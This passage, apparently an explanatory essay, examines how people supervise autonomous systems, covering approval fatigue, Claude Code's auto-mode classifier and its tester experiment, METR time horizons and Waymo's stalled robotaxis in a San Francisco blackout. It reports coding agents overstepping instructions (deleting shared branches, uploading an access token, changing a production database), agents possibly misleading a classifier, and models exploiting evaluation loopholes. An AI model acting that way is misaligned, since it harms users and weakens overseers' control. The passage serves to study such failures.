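# Unsupervised interaction between people and autonomous systems in law, infrastructure and military use

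## What it means for a system to act on people unsupervised

An autonomous system is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings, works out a response and carries it out without a person directing each step. Such systems refuse card payments, drive taxis, disconnect power stations, calculate welfare debts and, in war, select targets. In some of these uses a person checks every action before it takes effect, but in many others nobody does, or somebody does so only as a formality.

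An interaction is unsupervised when a system acts on or with a person while nobody who could stop the action is reviewing it. An auditor who reads the logs a month later is not supervising the interaction, because it is too late to stop it. Nor is a night guard who could shut the system down but isn't watching what it does.

In 2018, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, met experts in robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) to learn how people keep control of autonomous systems. The resulting report, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), describes an autonomous system as a closed loop of "sense-think-act": sensors take in information, control software processes it, and the machine acts without further human intervention. Such a system doesn't need AI, and the ICRC's simplest example is the anti-personnel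 landmine. A mine is very reliable, since it goes off whenever enough weight presses on it, but nobody can know who will step on it or when. The ICRC therefore distinguishes reliability, which is how rarely a system fails, from predictability, which is how well people can foresee what it will do in a particular circumstance.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, reserve "autonomy" for AI-driven systems and use "automation" for machines that follow fixed rules to a fixed result. The ICRC found no clear technical boundary between the two and uses one word for both. The wider usage is better for questions of supervision, because a customer whose payment is refused is no better off if a simple rule refused it than if a neural network did.

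### In, on and out of the loop

For example, that customer is at a station, buying a ticket by card, when her bank's fraud software scores the payment as suspicious. The bank can place its staff in three positions.

- With a human in the loop, the software cannot refuse the payment until a clerk approves the refusal.
- With a human on the loop, the software refuses the payment by itself, while a clerk watches the refusals on a screen and can lift any of them.
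- With a human out of the loop, the software refuses the payment at three in the morning with nobody at the desk, and the customer learns of it from the ticket machine.

The positions apply to particular functions, so one machine can combine them. The ICRC describes an armed drone whose operator controls the targeting remotely while the aircraft handles much of its own flight and navigation. A bank might likewise require a clerk's approval to close an account but leave individual payments to the software.

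Liu and Xu would set a system's autonomy according to risk. Machines would do routine work on their own and moderately risky work under human supervision, while in surgery or weapons use they would only assist and people would decide. This is a sensible default, but dangerous tasks sometimes also require fast decisions. Air defence, for example, is extremely high-risk, and an incoming missile leaves very little time to decide.

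### What effective supervision requires

Supervision takes more than putting a clerk at the desk. For a person on the loop, the ICRC lists continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening, such as a permanent communication link or physical controls. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), a review of how people supervise automated systems, adds understanding of the system. Liu and Xu add authority, meaning that the person's decision must actually take effect. We can consider the bank clerk without each of these five conditions in turn.

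Suppose the clerk sees a risk score and an account number, but not the customer's message telling the bank she would be travelling. He doesn't know enough about the situation to do much except agree with the score. Similarly, the ICRC points out that switching an aircraft from autopilot to manual control can be catastrophic if the pilot does not know the aircraft's current state.

A person who gets the message four seconds before a payment times out has time only to read the amount and press a key. Manheim and Homewood describe this as a mismatch of speeds, in which harm arrives before a person can understand and react. Air defence systems, for example, have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the system. The ICRC suggests giving operators time by building in an alert and a guaranteed delay before a weapon fires, but this helps only when the task can wait.

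A clerk with all the data and enough time may still not know which patterns the software reacts to or where it tends to go wrong. Manheim and Homewood point out that even active developers often cannot foresee what a change to a complex system will do, so watching a language model write code in real time gives little protection, whereas testing the code gives some. They also distinguish between slips, which a second reviewer can catch, and failures that none of the reviewers has the knowledge to recognise. Managers tend to miss this distinction and the fact that adding reviewers does not help with the second kind.

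A person can lose the authority to overrule a system without it being obvious. Software may restore a block a minute after a clerk lifts it, or the clerk's manager may count every override against him. Liu and Xu give the example of a doctor who disputes a diagnosis made by AI. They say the system must let the doctor change the diagnosis, and the changed diagnosis must be the one that takes effect.

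Last, the clerk may know what to do but find that the link to the payment network is down. Even when a person can intervene, the system needs a safe state to enter. Many civilian machines have a stop button, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a self-driving car that stops suddenly on a busy motorway creates a new danger. ICRC concludes that designers need fail-safe mechanisms for when human intervention is impossible or unsafe.

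In every one of these versions the clerk is still at his desk, and the bank can truthfully report that a person reviews its refusals. This is nominal review: a person formally approves but lacks the time, information or authority to change the result. Manheim and Homewood offer a crude measure that exposes it, the product of three rates:

coverage × detection × remediation

Coverage is the share of actions that someone reviews, detection is the share of errors in those actions that the reviewer notices, and remediation is the share of noticed errors that the reviewer corrects. Organisations mostly advertise coverage, but the share of all errors corrected is the product of the three, so if any one is zero, no errors are corrected. Suppose a bank clerk reviews 90% of refusals, notices 30% of the mistaken ones and reverses 80% of those in time. The review then corrects about 22% of the mistaken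 refusals (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8), and more than three quarters go through even though the clerk reviews nearly every refusal.

Human review in name only can be worse than no review. A bank that has a clerk check its system's decisions may see no need for other safeguards. The clerk may feel that the machine made the decision, a shift of responsibility that the ICRC calls the "moral buffer". Manheim and Homewood argue that an operator who claims to have a human in the loop has demonstrated nothing until it explains which risks that person can catch, and how.

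### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" to cover both control and oversight, which policy documents often conflate. Control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight is either part of governance or happens after the event, and it mostly serves to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to prevent future ones.

At the bank, the clerk's veto is a form of control, and so is a rule that the software may refuse single payments but never freeze a whole account. Such a rule is an operating limit, which fixes in advance the conditions under which a system may act and the actions it may take. Engineers use these limits widely. For example, automatic flight guidance has specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions, and a medical infusion pump has a range of permitted doses. The bank's weekly audit of refused payments, the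 complaints line and the regulator's fine are forms of oversight.

Oversight does not prevent anything by itself. If an auditor finds that software keeps refusing travellers' payments, travellers are protected only when somebody changes the software, and that change is control. Manheim and Homewood concede that the boundary between oversight and control depends on where one draws the system's limits. A factory line with a human inspector at the end may count as one system with a person in the loop, or as an automated line plus a separate inspector who repairs its output. Manheim and Homewood ask only that management choose a description and document it, because the choice affects how people run the line.

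For the customer at the station, the interaction was unsupervised if nobody could have stopped the refusal when it happened, however good the later audit. That is not always a serious failing, because some mistakes are easy to undo. Banks themselves often catch a fraud late and reverse the transaction. A bank can also apologise for a refused payment, but the customer has still missed her train. Where the harm is permanent, review after the event protects only the people who come later. Where little harm is possible, supervision may not be needed at all, and Manheim and Homewood mention a text-adventure game written by AI as a case where it is arguably unnecessary.

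### Why supervision lapses

Few organisations decide to leave their systems unsupervised. Supervision usually becomes impractical, or stops working while everyone assumes it continues.

Speed is the most obvious reason a system runs unsupervised. No person can watch a car's fuel injection pulse by pulse, so engineers set its limits beforehand and let it run. This works because an injector is a narrow and well-understood device. Control theory requires a known system and sufficient feedback. When the context changes or the range of possible actions is open, designers cannot specify all the limits in advance. Systems that are both fast and open-ended are the hardest to supervise, and Manheim and Homewood consider real-time human supervision often infeasible.

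Higher volume raises the labour cost of human review. If the bank's software flags 10,000 payments a day and a proper look at each takes two minutes, reviewing them all takes 333 hours, or 42 clerks working eight-hour shifts without a break. With only ten clerks, the bank can spend less than half a minute on each payment. The clerks' attention also declines after many routine requests for approval, an effect known as approval fatigue. According to Manheim and Homewood, limits set in advance can be harder to get right than a human check of each output, but they may be the only option when speed or staff costs make such checks unworkable.

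Communications can fail too. Operators of machines in space or deep under the sea cannot steer them directly because of the delay between an instruction and its effect, so they let the machines carry out tasks by themselves and supervise from a distance. If the communications link drops, the person on the loop can no longer supervise, even if supervision is officially required.

Supervision can also lapse when someone puts a system to a new use. Manheim and Homewood imagine a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take the wheel when heavy rain blinds the sensors. The owner then uses the same car to send the children to school, so no one in it can take over.

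The least intuitive cause is reliability. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation", writing about industrial plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. Much of the rest is watching for faults and taking over when the automation fails. People are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens. An operator who seldom runs the plant by hand also loses the skill to do so, and the sense of its current state needed to take over. Better automation therefore gives the operator less practice, while the failures that still reach a person tend to be the unusual ones. Manheim and Homewood cite Bainbridge to show that the problems with keeping humans in the loop are much older than AI, and their own list of failures includes boredom, routine and the decay of skills.

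A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Bainbridge's argument concerns attention and skill, but automation bias concerns belief, so even an alert, well-trained clerk can have it. Deferring to the machine can also be reasonable. If the software is right 99 times in 100, a clerk who approves everything is also right 99 times in 100, and one who disagrees with it will often be wrong. But the clerk is there to catch the one error, and a clerk who always defers will miss it. The ICRC warns that automation bias can prevent a person on the loop from exercising effective control even when they have awareness, time and a means of intervention. The five conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient.

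The clerk should not be left with the blame. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that "complacency" is often an excuse that lets an organisation avoid admitting that its safety goals and production goals conflict. Manheim and Homewood strongly agree, though they reject much else in his account, including the view that investigators construct situational awareness in hindsight. The point applies to the bank, where whoever hired ten clerks to do the work of 42 determined the quality of the review before it began.

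### Longer tasks and fewer points for review

The bank's software makes one small decision at a time. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps, carry out whole tasks, and these tasks are getting longer.

The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time humans take. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

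In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated in a January revision that horizons had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research and development, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

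*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running page of results, stresses that a horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs unattended, though people often misread it that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so they may finish three days of a programmer's work within one day.

Longer tasks give people fewer occasions to supervise, because someone who delegates work naturally checks it when it comes back. If she delegates 24 hours of programming in half-hour pieces, she sees 48 results. In eight-hour pieces she sees three, and as a single task, one. That one result depends on a long chain of steps, and an early mistake may affect everything after it. She could ask for interim reports, but there may be nothing finished to inspect until the end. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can trivially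 split it into independent pieces, and its typical example is the repair of a complex system in which each fix reveals the next fault. Every checkpoint she adds also takes some of the time she hoped to save.

The trend in METR's time horizons looks solid, but their level is a less reliable guide to ordinary work. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data on real work inside two AI companies and finds that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part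 of the gap between these figures and METR's arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert in the particular field may be much quicker, but part of it is surely that real work is messier than a test.

Naam's figures are not reassuring about supervision, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks on their own. For tasks worth two to four hours of human work, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for those worth four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's researchers are therefore giving agents half a day's work at a time, and the agents fail more often than they succeed. A reviewer has to work out which attempts succeeded, with fewer points at which to check than before.

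The reviewer also gets the least help from AI models where it would be most useful, on work that a person has to check because its quality is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are strongest at work that a computer can check automatically.

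The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until the system is in use. Safety therefore depends more on supervision during operation, which speed and cost have already made difficult.

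The eight cases that follow, from software operations to aviation, test which of the five conditions fails first in practice and whether limits and checks inside the system can replace a human supervisor.

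## Coding agents: replacing user approval with an automatic check

A coding agent is a language model connected to a programmer's tools. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the model responds with an action, like opening a file, changing a line or running a command. A program on the user's computer carries out the action and returns the output to the model, which chooses the next action. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the user stops it.

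Many of these actions affect only a copy of the code on the developer's own machine, where mistakes are easy to undo. But an agent that can run commands can reach anything the developer can, including shared code, cloud storage and the databases behind live services. Anthropic develops the Claude language models and Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on them. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from inside the company. Claude deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database, one that serves real users. In each case, Claude was pursuing the user's goal but went further than the user wanted.

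The traditional safeguard is the permission prompt. Before carrying out an action, the program shows the user the command and waits for them to approve or reject it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked for approval of every file change and every command in the shell, the text interface through which programmers give a computer instructions.

In principle, approval prompts allow good supervision, because the agent waits as long as necessary for an answer and a refusal stops the command. However, the prompt does not explain what the command will do, and after a hundred prompts the user has little reason to keep reading them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that a developer has to check both the code an agent writes and the actions it takes while writing it, often within a single task.

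### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports data on how people supervise agents. The data come from millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's public API, which other businesses use to build their own agents on Claude.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

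Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise the agent as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of whether anyone is watching for danger. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges. In the 91% of turns without an interruption, the user may have been following every step or may have been away.

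The API data cover a wider range of agents in less detail. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending an email, and had Claude classify them. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, though not necessarily to approve the action. The 73% figure is an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none but was nearly always right when it found nobody. At least a quarter of the actions had no human involvement. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

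### Approval fatigue

Users approve nearly all the prompts they see. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate in Claude Code when it first described auto mode, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97% by August. These figures don't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

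Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves shell commands in advance. Some of these rules allowed every command, and many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic estimates that developers using approval prompts must make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. If a developer got 200 prompts a day and took 30 seconds to read each one properly, she would spend an hour and 40 minutes on approvals, in pieces too short for her to do anything else in between.

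Reading approval prompts more carefully wouldn't always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the action was approved automatically. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly concludes from older research on phone permissions and browser warnings that showing people a request does not ensure that they understand it.

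### How auto mode decides

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, mainly for developers who would otherwise switch off approval prompts. A second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. By November, Anthropic's documentation listed it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, except for organisations that handle health data under special settings.

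Each action passes through a fixed sequence:

1. The program compares the action with rules that the user or her employer has written. A rule can allow the action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule so broad that it would let arbitrary code run.
2. Actions that only read information go ahead, as do edits to files inside the project folder, apart from certain protected files. Anthropic's reason for exempting edits is that developers can inspect them through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
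3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. Only the actions that it flags receive a slower review, in which the model reasons before deciding.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to proceed.

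The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations. Otherwise the agent could use them to get past the check, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something similar.

The automatic check blocks many actions by default, including releasing software to live users, mass deletion of cloud storage, granting access permissions, disabling automated tests and overwriting a project's shared history (a force-push). Most of these are soft denials, which the user can clear with an explicit request. For example, according to Anthropic's configuration guide, asking Claude to clean up a repository does not authorise a force-push, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does.

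Hard denials apply whatever the user says. The built-in one blocks sending private data or code to an outside destination. A user who wants to send it anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add their own hard denials.

After three consecutive blocks, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the program returns to asking the user. Repeated blocks suggest that either the agent is trying to do something it shouldn't or the classifier lacks information about the task. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so the agent skips the blocked action and continues with whatever else it can do. The program also denies an action when the classifier fails to return a verdict.

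Besides replacing approval prompts, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so users lose some of those questions too. In February, Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and called such stops an important kind of oversight.

Anthropic tested the original version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff and on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. The full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the dangerous ones. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, which would have brought back much of the annoyance auto mode was meant to remove. The full check's 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In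 most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Before changing the default, Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison between the check and human reviewers. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

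The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's performance did not change with the length of the session.

The fall from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands rejected is a direct measure of approval fatigue. But even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the failure, and shorter sessions would not fix the rest.

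Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved and allowed six that people refused. Subtraction gives the number of commands that the check and people both allowed, and the number that they both rejected.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

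Two imperfect reviewers can make a good one if their errors are independent. People missed 86.4% of the commands and the check missed 11.0%. If these errors had been independent, both would have missed 9.5% of the commands (the product of the two rates), or about 100, but the actual number was 110.

That small difference matters more when measured against the 116 commands that got past the check, since a person is added to catch some of them. If people's errors were independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of these commands, but they caught six. If each trial counts as a separate case, chance would produce a shortfall this large less than one time in a hundred. The shortfall is probably because some commands look more innocent than others to any person or model that reads only the text. Extra reviewers do little against errors of that kind, as Manheim and Homewood warned.

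If a person and the automatic check had both reviewed every command, they would therefore have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Even if people had caught 17% of what the check missed, the total would have reached only 91%, and someone would have had to answer every prompt.

### How far the result can be trusted

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, paid for the study and published the result in the announcement of its new default. That isn't a reason to dismiss the figures, but the study's design probably made people look worse than they are.

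The testers had no stake in the code. They were working in somebody else's test environment and could reasonably assume that nothing important would break, while a developer who approves a bad command may lose her own work or take down her employer's service. But people who know they are being evaluated are usually more careful than normal. It is hard to say which effect was stronger, though the lack of stakes would need to have had a very large effect to explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%.

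Claude Code's ordinary users seem able to pay attention when a question deserves it. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. The two figures measure different things, since people often reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous. Still, a plan is written in ordinary language and concerns something the user cares about. Asking people to approve plans and leaving individual commands to software looks like a better use of their attention, although the agent may not keep to an approved plan.

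Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the testers, these users had a stake in the work, but the comparison has other weaknesses. A model graded the harm, the sample contained only flagged sessions, and people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work.

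The check had an easy test, because the commands were clearly dangerous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues tried auto mode on 128 tasks where the user's aim was clear but its scope was deliberately vague. They judged 253 actions that changed something, and the system let through 81% of those that exceeded the user's authority. This was partly because 36.8% of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier did not review. When an agent could not find the usual command for a task, it often achieved the same effect by editing a file. Of the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Anthropic has strengthened the check since then, and most real work is less ambiguous, so the 81% does not predict how the check will perform in daily use. The result still shows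 how much the 89% depends on the danger being obvious.

Another problem is that even a careful reviewer can't always tell from a command's text what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command meant to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The command follows instructions in a separate file, so in one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, while in another it deletes the source code and its history. The researchers built an alternative, Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model objects, Caper discards the changes.

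Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches on 102 tasks with harm concealed in this way. Harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks with auto mode's built-in check and in 6.9% with Caper in its place. Both used the same model as reviewer, so the comparison isolates the value of seeing a command's effects. That model was a substitute, so the result doesn't measure the product that Anthropic ships. Caper can undo only what happens inside the copy. It couldn't undo an email or a payment once sent, so it has to block the network while it tests a command.

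The experiment supports the conclusion that a separate check is much better than a person clicking through routine prompts, as most people were doing. That does not mean the check is better than an engineer who reads one important command carefully, and Anthropic itself has described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action that way.

### The remaining 11%

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but objects that 11% of dangerous commands would still go through. He would also like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results, and thinks it would be more productive to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Such an operating limit has the advantage of working even when every reviewer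 is wrong.

How much harm the 11% represents depends on how many dangerous commands the agents propose. People in the experiment let through 7.8 times as many as the check did (910 against 116). If auto mode led developers to delegate more, and their agents attempted eight times as many dangerous actions as a result, about as many would get through as when people approved the commands. The change of default alone is unlikely to cause an increase that large, but delegation is growing. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports for Anthropic that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told her that he usually runs three or four sessions at once and had left one agent working from ten at night until five in the morning.

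For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, turns off auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each action himself, because a mistake there could be catastrophic. Users can also keep auto mode on and add a rule that always prompts them before particular commands. Selective review avoids the stream of trivial requests that wore down the testers, but it still relies on the reviewer being able to recognise a bad command.

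### Whether using agents erodes the skill to oversee them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) doubt that this ability will last. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they claim that using agents wears down the capacities people need to oversee them.

The argument begins with the user, who wants the task finished but must also judge whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and results faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will follow its plan or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time she also loses practice at the work itself, as Bainbridge's operators did, and a beginner may never learn it.

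Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that was absent from the factories Bainbridge wrote about. AI companies use human approval to train and evaluate their systems, and a tired overseer tends to approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. Training on those approvals may therefore favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are harder to scrutinise and make the next overseer's judgment worse.

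The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Fatigue and shortcuts are well documented. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on studies of other kinds of automation, early work on people who write essays with AI, and developers' accounts of their own experience. The August experiment doesn't establish a loss of skill, since a decline within one session is tiredness, which may pass after a night's sleep. The feedback loop is a reasonable worry, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

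Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is already under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary, but argue that reading explanations takes the same attention that is already failing, and that no interface can make up for a shift that is too long. A third objection is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, which they say assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

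Their remedies fall into six groups, some for the companies that build agents and some for the employers that use them:

- Strategic friction makes the user think before she approves, for example by having her record her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation.
- Decision design reserves approvals for matters that need human judgment, presents related changes together and leaves mechanical checks to software.
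- Behavioural monitoring tracks signs that review has become automatic, such as shorter review times with no change in the approval rate.
- Training includes regular work without AI, so that people keep the expertise they need to judge its output.
- Scheduling provides breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts for long-running work.
- Role design gives the review to a qualified person who doesn't benefit from approving the result, and removes targets that reward volume.

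Auto mode is a partial example of decision design. It takes routine approvals away from people but does nothing to keep those people in practice. A developer who receives finished work each morning has less contact with the work than one who approved every step.

The August experiment also used a monitoring technique that Mitchell and colleagues suggest, which is to plant known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices. The vendor's fake command was a canary. An employer could test its own engineers the same way to learn how well they review production changes, instead of guessing from the average of 1,053 other people.

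Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could reuse to judge performance, and that users may dislike systems designed to slow them down. Breaks, unaided practice and a second engineer to approve each sensitive change would also use up some of the time that the agents save. That would be a waste on a test project but may well be worthwhile for a payments database. The employer has to set the time aside in advance, because a developer with a deadline has a strong incentive to press "approve".

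## Robotaxis in a blackout: when every car asks for help at once

Like a coding agent, a driverless taxi, or robotaxi, asks a person for help when it is unsure. A coding agent delays only its user while it waits for an answer, but a robotaxi waits on a public road, where it can delay other traffic. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Staff at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, could not keep up because so many of its cars asked for help at about the same time.

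### How a driverless car asks for help

Software on board a Waymo car steers, brakes and decides when to go, with nobody at the wheel. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a remote assistance agent. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), agents answer these specific requests with information or advice, which the software can use or reject. They do not monitor particular cars.

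Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter (2026) that requests range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Agents answer in seconds on average, then return to a shared pool to wait for another car. The software resolves most of its questions itself before the agent replies.

Remote driving differs from remote assistance in that a person elsewhere controls the car in real time. It needs a fast, continuous connection and one person per car, while a remote assistant can serve many cars in an hour. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but has used it only in training. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

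For most of a Waymo journey, the human is out of the loop. When the car sends a question to an agent and waits for the answer, a human is in the loop for that one decision. The software determines when to send a question, so its confident mistakes never reach an agent. Agents also make mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, even though the software is supposed to reject unsafe advice.

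### The evening of 20 December

The outage followed a fire at a substation run by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). According to Fortune, the outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in the city. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

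Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software asks an agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The software could evidently handle these crossings, although Waymo did not say how many of them an agent had confirmed.

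The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and by Waymo's account this caused its cars no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

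Waymo's filing doesn't explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set just before 5 p.m., so darkness may have lowered the software's confidence in what its sensors detected, but that is only a guess.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport and emergency services, reports problems earlier and later than those Waymo describes. When the first fire crew reached the substation at 2:20 p.m., a Waymo car was blocking traffic, and firefighters had to spend time moving it. Another stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. City staff had called Waymo's emergency hotline about that car at 5:28 p.m. and at 5:55 were still asking when somebody would come. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, which prevented new trips but didn't clear the cars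 already in the street.

Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and told the company to get its cars off the road.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo points out that some of the 1,593 stops had nothing to do with dark signals, since bad traffic also holds up cars. The city concedes that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the outage itself, but it identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless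 cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

### What went wrong

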